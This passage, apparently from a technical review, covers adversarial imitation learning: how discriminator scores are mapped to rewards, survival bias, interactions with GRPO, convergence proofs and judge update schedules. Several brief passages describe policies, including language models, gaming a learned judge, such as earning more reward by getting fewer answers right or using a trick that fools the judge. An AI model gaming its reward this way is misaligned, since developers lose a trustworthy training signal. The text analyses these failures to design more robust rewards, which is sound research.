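The discriminator can now learn whether ending is good. If the expert finishes quickly, absorbing states make up a larger share of its data than of a looping policy's, so their reward is high. If the expert never falls, absorbing states appear only among the negative examples, so the discriminator heavily penalises falling. The discounted sum of absorbing-state rewards could be added directly to the return, as γ / (1 − γ) times the reward for one step, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the critic learn the value of the absorbing state step by step.

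Discriminator-Actor-Critic tests its method, DAC, on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing states, the policy failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. DAC also trains both the policy and the discriminator on stored samples, which cut the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of about ten on average.

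The logit also needs this correction. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's samples, so most logits are negative and the policy learns to end episodes early.

### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue that the logit alone is enough. They call a reward neutral if it can be positive or negative. They assume a perfect discriminator, with which the expert's action earns R. Under a positive mapping, any other action earns 0, so a policy can follow the expert until just before the goal and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This earns more than finishing if the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and most systems set it close to 1. Under a neutral mapping, a wrong action earns −R, so each loop loses about as much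 as it gains and finishing always earns more.

The experiment used five small grid worlds. In the first two, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the policy can also end it by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
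| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The third row uses no demonstrations. An agent given a constant penalty solved the empty room completely, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty.

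DAC did badly with four doors because it uses the same absorbing state for every ending. Opening the wrong door leads to the same state as opening the right one, and that state's score can outweigh the score of the action that led there. The DAC results come from Jena and colleagues' own version, which did not reuse stored samples.

The logit's lead over log D is less certain. Each figure covers 60 episodes from three training runs, too few to separate 0.97 from 0.93. The argument for neutral rewards also depends on a perfect discriminator whose scores balance around zero, which is not the case early in training. These tasks take only about ten steps, so negative logits may have had little time to do harm.

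The best mapping depends on the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared several mappings across four adversarial methods. The positive logarithmic reward worked well on typical continuous-control tasks, while the supposedly unbiased one worked well only on particular kinds of task. Many standard control tasks reward a robot for staying upright, so the positive reward's survival bias helps.

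### Rewards without a ceiling

A reward with no upper limit can also destabilise training. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, with random ones on three control tasks, using 11 runs per method. The deterministic policies need about a tenth as many environment samples, but they failed in more than 36% of runs, while the random policies converged every time.

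Their explanation treats a deterministic policy as a Gaussian distribution over actions whose width shrinks to zero. Unless the Gaussian is centred exactly on the expert's action, the policy gives that action almost no probability. An ideal discriminator D therefore outputs a value close to 1 for that action, and both the reward −log(1 − D) and the gradient grow without limit. In several failed runs, the discriminator's output did move very close to 1.

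Wang and colleagues also argue that the logit makes explosions less likely, because D has to be higher before the logit passes a given limit. This is true, but the difference is tiny, since −log(1 − D) passes 5 at D = 0.99326 and the logit does at D = 0.99331. If the logit trains more stably, the reason is probably something else, such as its negative values for poor samples.

Their other remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5. Adding it to the most recent of their three deterministic methods made failed runs much rarer and kept the advantage in sample efficiency.

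### A mapping found by search

The mappings described so far come from divergences. Chirra and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for one that trains good policies. The search started with log D, −log(1 − D), the logit and FAIRL, each written as a short program. In each round, the language model received pairs of programs with their scores and wrote new programs that combined them. Each new program then served as the reward for a complete training run. Its score was the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly how far one set of samples would have to move to become the other. The best programs went into the next round.

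The search tried 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the Atari game Space Invaders. The winner, with x as the logit, was

reward = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

The new mapping equals sigmoid(x) · sigmoid(2x), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that falls toward zero faster than D does. Chirra and colleagues found that logits near −2 usually came from almost random behaviour. At a logit of −2, GAIL's mapping gives a reward of 0.13, or 18% of its reward at a logit of zero. The new mapping gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward at a logit of zero. It therefore gives almost no reward for random behaviour but still rewards improvement among moderately good samples.

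On Space Invaders, the method, called DAIL, brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than GAIL, the best of the older mappings, did, and raised the game score by 12.5%. Chirra and colleagues then tested it on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations and 16 runs per task. It clearly performed best on the games. On the robots, its average was significantly better, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. Two more searches, one on a different game, found similar functions.

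The advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised. On the three games, an expert scores 1 and a random policy 0:

| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The search used a gradient penalty, so the mapping may partly suit that choice.

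DAIL's reward doesn't correspond to any valid divergence, so there is no proof that training will converge to the expert. The reward is also always positive, so it still has survival bias. None of the games rewards finishing early, and every robot episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the tests could not reveal any harm from that bias. On a task like the robot arm's, the mapping would need absorbing states or another correction.

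In a comparison directly relevant to VARL, Chirra and colleagues tested the formula's two parts separately on Space Invaders, and the plain sigmoid, which is D itself, did worst. It is unclear whether this holds for language models, because GRPO changes what effect the mapping from score to reward can have.

### What GRPO cancels and what it keeps

When a judge gives one score to a whole answer, survival bias disappears. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding 0.69 to every reward changes nothing. The division by the standard deviation also cancels any constant factor. The shape of the mapping still matters. Suppose three answers have logits of −4, −2 and 0:

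| Reward | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −1.28 | 0.11 | 1.16 |
| Logit | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| D | −0.94 | −0.45 | 1.39 |
| −log(1 − D) | −0.88 | −0.52 | 1.40 |

The middle answer gets slight encouragement from log D and clear discouragement from D, though the judge and the answers are the same.

The division also limits the damage from an unbounded reward, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. But one extreme score leaves the other seven answers with almost the same advantage, about −0.38 each, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them were better.

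The sign matters again if the judge scores each token and the algorithm adds up the scores. At D = 0.5, −log(1 − D) gives a 400-token answer a total reward of 277 and a 300-token answer 208. Subtracting the group's mean keeps this difference, so the policy learns to write longer answers. With log D, which is negative, it learns to write shorter ones. If the algorithm averages over tokens instead, both answers get 0.69, and subtracting the mean removes it.

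The sign of the mapped score also matters when it is multiplied by a verifier's output, because a wrong answer then earns exactly zero. A correct answer with a D of 0.3 earns −1.20 with log D and −0.85 with the logit, so GRPO would favour wrong answers over it. Damani and colleagues show that VARL's expected reward is the share of correct answers times the average mapped score. If that average is negative, the policy can raise its reward by getting fewer answers right.

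The mapping from the judge's score, D, to the reward must therefore be positive and bounded. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive but unbounded, and an answer with a D of 0.999 would earn ten times as much as one with a D of 0.5. Rewards that vary this much can make the policy's updates noisy and unstable. Using D itself as the reward is the simplest choice that meets both requirements.

### Keeping the policy's answers apart

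GRPO learns only from differences among the policy's own answers, while a discriminator learns to separate those answers from the expert's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these objectives conflict in GAD, the distillation method with a pairwise discriminator. For a given teacher score and average policy score, GAD's loss is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same.

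Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two policy answers average 0. If both score 0, the loss is 0.127. If the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1, the loss rises to 0.181, because the loss curves upward and raising one score increases it more than lowering the other reduces it. The two-class loss also curves upward in the logit, so the same argument applies to GAIL and VARL.

An ideal discriminator would still score different answers differently, because its score is the log density ratio. But a trained discriminator usually has only one teacher answer per prompt to learn from, and the loss on each prompt moves the scores of different answers closer together.

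GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies errors when the scores are close together. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and each score is off by about 0.1, the errors are about as large as the advantages.

Cui and colleagues measured how often this happens when GAD distils GPT-5-Chat into a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They divided the standard deviation of each group's scores by that of all scores at the same training step. This relative spread was below 0.25 in about 15% of GAD's groups at the beginning, middle and end of training. With their correction, GRGC, it was below 0.25 in less than 2% of groups, and each of those consisted of eight identical answers.

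GRGC changes the training in two places. While the discriminator trains, an extra penalty pushes the eight scores apart. It sorts them and compares them with eight targets taken from a bell curve around the group's mean:

penalty = average of (sorted score − target)²

The targets lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the mean. The penalty is added to the pairwise loss with a weight of only 0.01. Before the policy update, GRGC standardises the scores and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A standardised score of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and a score of 2 becomes 2.83, so clear differences grow relative to small ones. GRPO computes its advantages from these transformed scores. The two steps add about 0.1% to the training time.

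The table shows scores on the LMSYS test prompts, graded by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher scored 51.2.

| Policy | Fine-tuned | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.0 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

GRGC also won on three other test sets and with a second teacher, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0. The trend was the same with a different grader and with human raters. Sampling more answers did not solve the problem. With 16 answers per prompt instead of eight, the smallest Llama model trained with GAD improved only from 42.6 to 42.7.

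The narrow spread can't be the whole explanation. After one epoch of adversarial training, the penalty alone lowered the 3B Qwen model's score from 48.4 to 47.5, the power step alone raised it to 48.9, and the two together raised it to 50.2. After two epochs, the penalty alone did help, with a score of 49.6 against GAD's 48.5. Cui and colleagues suggest that the penalty first organises the scores without making the best answers stand out, and that the power step then makes them stand out.

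The penalty also spreads the scores in whatever order the discriminator already has them, so it can magnify a wrong ranking as easily as a right one. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise to the scores, the top answer stayed on top in 91% of GRGC's groups and 80% of GAD's. GRGC's rankings are therefore more stable, but a shortcut such as length can also produce a stable ranking. Some groups may have a narrow spread because their answers are equally good, and GRGC then still teaches the policy to prefer one of them.

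## Why training oscillates and when it settles

Even with a well-chosen judge and reward mapping, an adaptive reward loop may never settle. Each learner follows a gradient computed against the other's current parameters, and the other's next update makes that gradient outdated. A single model trained on a fixed loss can keep lowering it with small enough steps, but two learners with opposing goals have no shared loss to lower, so they can circle the point where both would stop without reaching it. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes one adversarial discriminator's erratic scores partly to this simultaneous training and partly to the discriminator being a classifier.

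### One number per player

In the smallest example, the policy always produces a number x and the expert always produces 0. The judge is a number y, and it rewards each sample with −y times the sample. The expert gets 0 and the policy gets −xy, so the expert leads by xy. The judge is trained to raise this lead and the policy is trained to lower it. At x = 0 and y = 0, the policy matches the expert, the judge scores everything the same, and neither can improve by changing its number.

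Suppose both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment:

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Squaring both lines and adding them gives 1.01 · (x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 1% a step, or 2.7-fold in 100 steps, and the pair spirals outward, completing a turn about every 63 steps. When x reaches zero, y is near its largest value, so the policy overshoots, and the judge starts lowering y only after x has become negative. Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't reverse it, because the squared distance grows by a factor of one plus the square of the step size.

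In GAIL, the policy and the judge take turns updating instead. If the policy moves first and the judge then updates using the new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so (x, y) moves around a slightly flattened circle forever.

A penalty on the judge's parameter stops this. If the judge maximises xy − 0.25y², where the second term is a penalty of strength 0.5, its update becomes y + 0.1 · (x − 0.5y). With simultaneous steps, the squared distance now shrinks by an average of 4% a step, to under 2% of its starting value after 100 steps. It still grows by 1% on a step where y is zero, and shrinks by about 9% on a step where x is zero.

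A stronger penalty isn't always better:

| Strength of the penalty | Long-run change in squared distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1% |
| 0.5 | −4% |
| 2 | −19% |
| 10 | −2% |

At strength 10, y stays near a tenth of x, so the policy gets only a weak push toward the expert.

### The same game in image generation

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses almost the same game for generative adversarial networks (GANs). Its version, the Dirac-GAN, uses the two-class loss. Near equilibrium, its equations are those of the toy game with both gradients halved.

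Simultaneous steps provably move away from equilibrium at any learning rate. Even with infinitely small steps, the distance from equilibrium stays constant, so large steps are not the only cause of the oscillation. Alternating steps produced stable cycles, and giving the two players different learning rates didn't help. Penalizing the squared slope of the discriminator brings convergence from a nearby start. In this game, that penalty is the same as the penalty on y.

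The gradient penalty common in imitation learning pulls the discriminator's slope toward one, but the slope should be zero at equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP and DRAGAN, whose penalties are not centred on zero, fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP has nevertheless worked well in practice.

They also extend the proof for zero-centred penalties to general networks, assuming that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any deviation, and that training starts close enough to equilibrium.

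The toy example exaggerates the problem because its expert and policy each produce a single point, so their samples never overlap until training has succeeded. Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that GANs can converge without a penalty when both distributions are spread over a continuous range. In other ways the example is easier than imitation learning, because its gradients are exact and it has no environment. A policy in imitation learning estimates its gradient by trial and error, and the noise in that estimate would keep the policy and discriminator moving around the equilibrium even with damping.

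### Convergence proofs for imitation

For imitation with general reward functions, *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* established convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradients vanish but the policy may not match the expert; stronger guarantees require more restrictive assumptions.

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, studied the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The policy is a matrix that multiplies the state, and the judge is a pair of matrices that set the cost. With alternating gradient steps, both converge to a unique equilibrium, and the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

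This result covers the last policy, but its conditions are strict. The starting policy must already keep the system stable, and the gradients must be exact. If the judge learns too fast relative to the policy, the costs may grow until the system becomes unstable, and if it learns too slowly, the convergence argument fails. The judge also needs a penalty that curves upward everywhere. Cai and colleagues show that the equilibrium is the expert's policy when there is no penalty, but adding one can shift it.

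*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) covers much more general environments. It assumes that the judge's objective is strongly concave in the judge's parameters, so the judge has a single best setting that gradient steps approach quickly. The paper's algorithms nearly reach that setting before every policy step, whereas GAIL takes only one judge step. In the toy example with a penalty of 0.5, a fully trained judge sits at y = 2x, so a policy step of 0.1 takes x to 0.8x and the rotation disappears. With TRPO, the policy update GAIL uses, the gap to the expert shrinks as 1/√T over T policy steps, or as 1/T if the policy also receives a bonus for randomness.

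Training can oscillate even with a fully trained discriminator if the policy moves too far in each update. Chirra and colleagues describe a loop that trains the discriminator to its optimum and then maximises the policy's reward, and they state that it converges to the expert. But in the two-action example, where the expert picks A 80% of the time, the policy can alternate between the two actions. If it always picks A, the optimal discriminator scores A at 0.44 and B at 1, so the policy switches to always picking B. The retrained discriminator then scores A at 1 and B at 0.17, and the policy switches back. The expert's distribution is a fixed point, but the loop never reaches it unless the policy takes smaller steps.

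Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, proved that training with single alternating steps converges for two-layer networks. Over T steps, the gap falls as 1/√T, apart from a bias due to the judge's penalty, but the required width grows as T⁶, so doubling the number of steps requires 64 times the width. Such wide networks behave almost like linear functions of their parameters, which restores the near-convexity the proof needs. The density ratio between expert and policy must also stay bounded on average, so the policy can't neglect regions the expert visits often.

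*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) gives each player a no-regret algorithm, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. If both players use one, their average play approaches equilibrium, and neither has to solve its problem fully in each round. The total shortfall grows as √K over K episodes, so the average shortfall falls as 1/√K, and halving the average takes four times as many episodes. A separate error depends on the number of demonstrations, and more training doesn't reduce it. The proof applies to an algorithm that uses a finite table of states and actions and adds a bonus for exploring rarely tried ones. A neural-network version, without the guarantee, did about as well as GAIL on control tasks.

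*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gets faster rates by penalising the judge for large rewards and the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which can come from behavioural cloning. With K episodes and N expert trajectories, the gap falls as 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the gap tenfold takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times in earlier results of similar generality.

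However, this gap includes the penalties, so it measures the distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game. Weaker penalties bring that equilibrium closer to the expert but eventually loosen the bound. Zhou and colleagues note that their rates don't apply directly to the unpenalised problem, where any method needs more data in the worst case if the expert behaves randomly.

| Analysis | Main restriction | Judge's training | What the guarantee covers |
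|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Linear dynamics, quadratic costs | One step at a time | The last policy |
| Guan and colleagues | Strongly concave judge objective | Nearly complete before each policy step | The average of the policies' gaps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Extremely wide networks | One step at a time | A mixture of all policies |
| Shani and colleagues | Finite table of states and actions | One step at a time | A mixture of all policies |
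| Zhou and colleagues | Convex set of rewards, two penalties | One step at a time | A mixture, in the penalised game |

### What an average guarantee means for a checkpoint

The mixture policy in these theorems picks one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The theorems don't cover averaging the parameters of the saved networks.

A mixture of policies can do well while the last policy does badly. If the toy starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and runs for 100 simultaneous steps without a penalty, the last policy is at −1.41, further from the expert than at the start, but the 100 policies before it average −0.08. Each step adds 0.1x to y, so these policies sum to ten times the total change in y, and their average must be close to zero unless y has become very large.

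A mixture can even match the expert when none of its members does. Suppose the expert always writes 300 words, while half the checkpoints write 100 and half write 500. The mixture averages 300 words, so a judge whose score is linear in length can't distinguish it from the expert. A judge that also uses squared length can, because the average squared length is 130,000 for the mixture and 90,000 for the expert. The guarantee therefore depends on which differences the judge can express.

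The bound from Guan and colleagues is more useful for choosing a checkpoint. It applies to the average of the policies' gaps, each measured under the reward function that is worst for that policy. At least one policy must have a gap no larger than this average, and a randomly chosen policy has the average gap in expectation. But the theorem doesn't identify which policy is best.

A developer who wants to release one model should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare them on a test outside the loop. Guarantees about averages are no reason to prefer the last checkpoint. The loop's own payoff is also a poor way to choose. In the toy example, the payoff xy is zero when the policy matches the expert, but also when y is zero and the policy is farthest from the expert.

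### C-GAIL

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) applied control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system to a desired state. In their desired state, the policy equals the expert's and D is one half everywhere. They treat each value of D and each action probability as changing continuously, so their analysis leaves out network parameters and step sizes.

Training can stay at the desired state only if neither learner's update moves it away. The discriminator's update is zero there, but the policy's update is not zero if GAIL's optional entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, is included. With D at one half, every action earns the same imitation reward, so only the bonus still affects the policy. In the two-action example with an ideal discriminator, a bonus of weight 0.1 moves the resting point from choosing A 80% of the time to about 76%.

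Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL can't converge to the expert, even with unlimited data and model capacity. They also show that the desired state becomes an equilibrium when the entropy bonus is removed, so their result explains a bias in where training would settle, not why it oscillates. They prefer to keep the bonus because it encourages exploration and limits overfitting.

To make the desired state stable, they add a controller, an extra term in the update, to each learner. The discriminator's controller pulls D toward one half in proportion to its distance from it. In practice, this means subtracting a penalty from the discriminator's objective:

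(k / 2) · average of (D − ½)²

The average is over expert and policy samples, and k sets the strength. The formula is the same whether D assigns high values to expert samples or to policy samples. The policy's controller cancels the drift caused by the entropy bonus, but it uses the expert's probability for each action.

The stability proof covers a one-step setting, in which an episode ends after one action. Each state-action pair's score and probability then evolve independently of every other pair's. Luo and colleagues prove that, with both controllers at suitable strengths, training converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The one-step equations don't require the action probabilities to sum to one, so the policy's controller cancels, among other things, a drift that a real policy wouldn't have.

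Near the desired state, the two-class loss alone pulls D back with strength 8cE, where c is the probability of the state and E is the expert's probability of the action. The controller adds k to this damping. The loss provides some damping for common actions, but almost all the damping for rare ones comes from the controller.

The version Luo and colleagues tested controls only the discriminator, because nobody knows the expert's action probabilities. They acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting. It also does not remove the entropy drift.

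They added the penalty to DAC, the variant of GAIL with absorbing states, and trained on five simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each. The table gives the gradient steps needed to reach 95% of the maximum return, and the mean and standard deviation of the final return.

| Task | Steps, DAC | Steps, controlled | Return, DAC | Return, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 130,000 | 80,000 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
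| Hopper | 510,000 | 60,000 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 20,000 | 10,000 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 920,000 | 340,000 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker | 430,000 | 410,000 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

The controller made training much faster on Hopper but hardly changed the speed on Walker. It reduced the range of oscillation more than threefold on Walker and about tenfold on Ant. On Reacher, DAC's return kept spiking after it had matched the expert's, while the controlled version's did not. On all five tasks, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the expert's at the end of training was less than half as large with the controller.

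With plain GAIL, values of k from 0.1 to 10 generally gave faster and steadier training than training without the controller. On five Atari games, the controller raised GAIL's average score on four and slightly lowered it on Seaquest. Steadier training didn't always mean a higher score. Adding the controller to a diffusion-based discriminator lowered the return on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207, which is closer to the expert's 4,228. In a separate comparison, behavioural cloning averaged a higher return than controlled GAIL on three of the five control tasks.

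A lower discriminator learning rate might have provided part of the controller's benefit by reducing oscillation. The DAC experiments started with a rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate that Orsini and colleagues found best for discriminators without a regulariser inside the network.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

C-GAIL's one-step assumption fits language models better than robots. When a judge scores a whole answer, that answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the policy doesn't influence its future states. That influence complicates the proofs for control.

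However, the damping from the two-class loss is probably weak. In the one-step equations it is proportional to E, and any particular long answer has a tiny probability. Expert and policy answers overlap only in features such as topic or phrasing. If a judge can recognise individual answers, its expert and policy training samples hardly overlap, which is closer to the Dirac-GAN. This is a reason to add explicit damping to a language-model judge, although Luo and colleagues tested their penalty only on control tasks and games.

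GRPO may undo some of that damping. The penalty works in the toy example because a smaller y makes the policy take smaller steps, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the steps large. If the policy in the toy example always moved by 0.1 in the direction the judge favoured, however small y was, it would keep moving even next to the equilibrium. Dropping the division, as VARL does, or lowering the policy's learning rate over time would help.

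When the judge is a deep network, its objective is not concave in its parameters. A penalty on those parameters could make the objective strongly concave only if it outweighed all the upward curvature. PARED's judge is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its objective is already concave, and a small penalty makes it strongly concave. A developer who values predictable training has some reason to prefer such a simple judge, although it can't assess qualities that its features leave out.

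Developers don't fully train language-model judges before each policy update either, and a large judge trained that way on finite data could memorise it. The proofs that assume a near-optimal judge avoid memorisation by restricting the judge or assuming unlimited data.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues also assumes a bounded density ratio, which is unrealistic for long text. If the expert is 1.1 times as likely as the policy to choose each token of a 300-token answer, it is about 2.6 trillion times as likely to write the whole answer. The policy will almost never produce that answer, so the judge's reward for it has little effect on training.

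Starting close to equilibrium is easier to arrange, because language-model policies usually begin from a pretrained or fine-tuned model, whereas many control policies begin from random weights. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument for a pretrained control policy. Even assuming a near-optimal discriminator and small, clipped policy updates, it claims only local convergence to a stationary point.

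No theorem gives a way to check whether a fine-tuned language model starts close enough for training to settle, and the experimental results are mixed. GAD trained stably after its warm-up, but VARL's story lengths swung widely with full-text input, even though its policy and discriminator had started as copies of the same model.

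## Scheduling the updates and keeping old samples

No theorem gives the right learning speed for a language-model judge, so developers find it by experiment. A judge that falls behind rewards whatever the policy has just learned to exploit. A judge that gets too far ahead rejects every policy answer and gives little guidance about which ones are better. Developers commonly adjust the balance in five ways:

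| Adjustment | Imbalance it corrects | Effect of too much |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, which trains the judge before the policy starts | An untrained judge gives random rewards | The judge learns the starting policy's quirks and rejects all its answers |
| More judge updates per policy update | The judge lags behind the policy | The judge overfits, and each round costs more |
| Separate learning rates | One learner changes faster than the other can follow | The slower learner hardly improves |
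| Skipping judge updates when its accuracy is high | The judge is too far ahead | The judge stops learning, and the policy can exploit it |
| Averaging the judge's weights over time | The reward jumps from one update to the next | The reward lags behind the policy |

### Keeping the judge in step

Warm-up matters most when the policy starts out competent. Orsini and colleagues pretrained control policies by behavioural cloning, but the policies usually got worse quickly once adversarial training began, because the discriminator and critic still had random weights. In most tasks, pretraining helped very little overall. GAD did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when its discriminator had no warm-up.

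*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a complete schedule for its method, R-AIRL, which trains language models on expert reasoning. The judge first trains alone for 250 steps. Over the next 400 steps, it is updated three times for each policy update, at twice the policy's starting learning rate. The paper argues that a judge with only one update per round stays undertrained and gives noisy, exploitable rewards. Its ablations don't vary the number of updates, so it is unclear how much the extra ones help. The schedule didn't prevent every failure: on school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% when the judge scored each answer once, at the end, but only 38.4% when it scored every token.

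In the toy game from the previous section, extra judge updates can speed up convergence when the judge is penalized. With a penalty of 0.5 and alternating updates, each policy update shrinks the squared distance from equilibrium by about 5% if the judge updates once, 23% if it updates five times, and 43% if it updates 20 times, but by only 36% if the judge is fully trained. Without the penalty, extra judge updates just make the judge and policy circle faster.

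Skipping updates when the judge's accuracy is high, as RAL's accuracy gate does, can leave a new exploit uncorrected. Suppose the threshold is 90% and half of each batch comes from the policy. If a tenth of the policy's answers use a trick that fools the judge, and the judge classifies everything else correctly, its accuracy is 95%. The gate blocks the update that would train the judge to catch the trick. Unless a forced update comes first, the judge won't train again until a fifth of the policy's answers use the trick.

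Averaging adds a delay. RAL's reward copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the trained judge at each update, so it takes about 140 updates to cover half of any change. In the toy game with simultaneous steps and the same penalty, the squared distance shrinks by 4% a step without averaging. If the policy follows a copy that moves 10% of the way toward the judge each step, the squared distance grows by about 1.5% a step. If the copy moves 50% of the way, it shrinks by 2%. Averaging is therefore safe only if the policy changes slowly compared with the copy.

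### The two-time-scale rule

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard argument for separate learning rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator settles near its best response to each version of the generator, so the generator follows a gradient from a discriminator that is nearly up to date. A generator that changes too fast keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before the generator has used what the discriminator learned in the old ones.

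In the proof, both learning rates shrink over time. Each must shrink slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, so that learning doesn't stall early, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, so that noise dies out. The generator's rate must also become negligible compared with the discriminator's. For example, at step n the generator's rate could be 1/n and the discriminator's 1/n^0.6. The discriminator's rate is then about 16 times the generator's at step 1,000 and about 250 times at step 1,000,000.

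Under these and some further assumptions, training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither learner can improve by making a small change alone. With equal time scales, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a region around the solution, and that region can be very large.

Another of the assumptions is that the discriminator would settle if the generator were held fixed. The toy game without a penalty violates this assumption, because for any fixed nonzero x, the judge's y keeps changing by 0.1x at every step. This probably explains why Mescheder and colleagues found that different learning rates didn't help on the Dirac-GAN. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay to satisfy the assumption.

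The experiments used constant rates and compared the best pair with the best single rate. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features of generated and real images; lower is better.

| Model and images | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | Distance, separate rates | Distance, single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
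| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Heusel and colleagues explain that the rule concerns how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator. This depends on the losses, the architectures and the optimiser as well as the learning rates, so a higher generator rate can still mean a smaller disturbance. They therefore see no conflict between the rule and their DCGAN settings, where the generator's rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. By the same reasoning, the very low discriminator rates that worked best for Orsini and colleagues don't contradict the rule.

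The two-time-scale rule is hard to apply because it gives no ratio of learning rates that a developer can copy. Searching over two rates also gives more chances of finding a good setting than searching over one, which may account for part of the improvement. Even when the loop converges, the result may be bad. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, point out that the rule can lead to an equilibrium in which the generator has collapsed to a few kinds of output.

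### How a judge forgets

Even when its updates are well timed, a judge can forget what it learned earlier. If it trains only on current samples, a fault that the policy has dropped no longer appears among the negatives, so nothing in training keeps that fault's score low. The policy can then return to the fault and earn a good reward.

This is partly a property of the density ratio. An ideal discriminator rewards any fault that the policy commits less often than the expert does, as with the hacks in Countdown-Code. That is correct if the goal is to match the expert's frequencies, but few developers want the reward to bring back a mistake.

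A real network adds a second problem, because learning about new samples can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran showed this using real data arranged in eight clusters on a circle. Their generator put all its points in one small region, and the discriminator learned to score that region low and the rest of the plane higher. When the points moved, the scores changed with them, and the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generated points from step 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving around the circle indefinitely. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) makes the same diagnosis.

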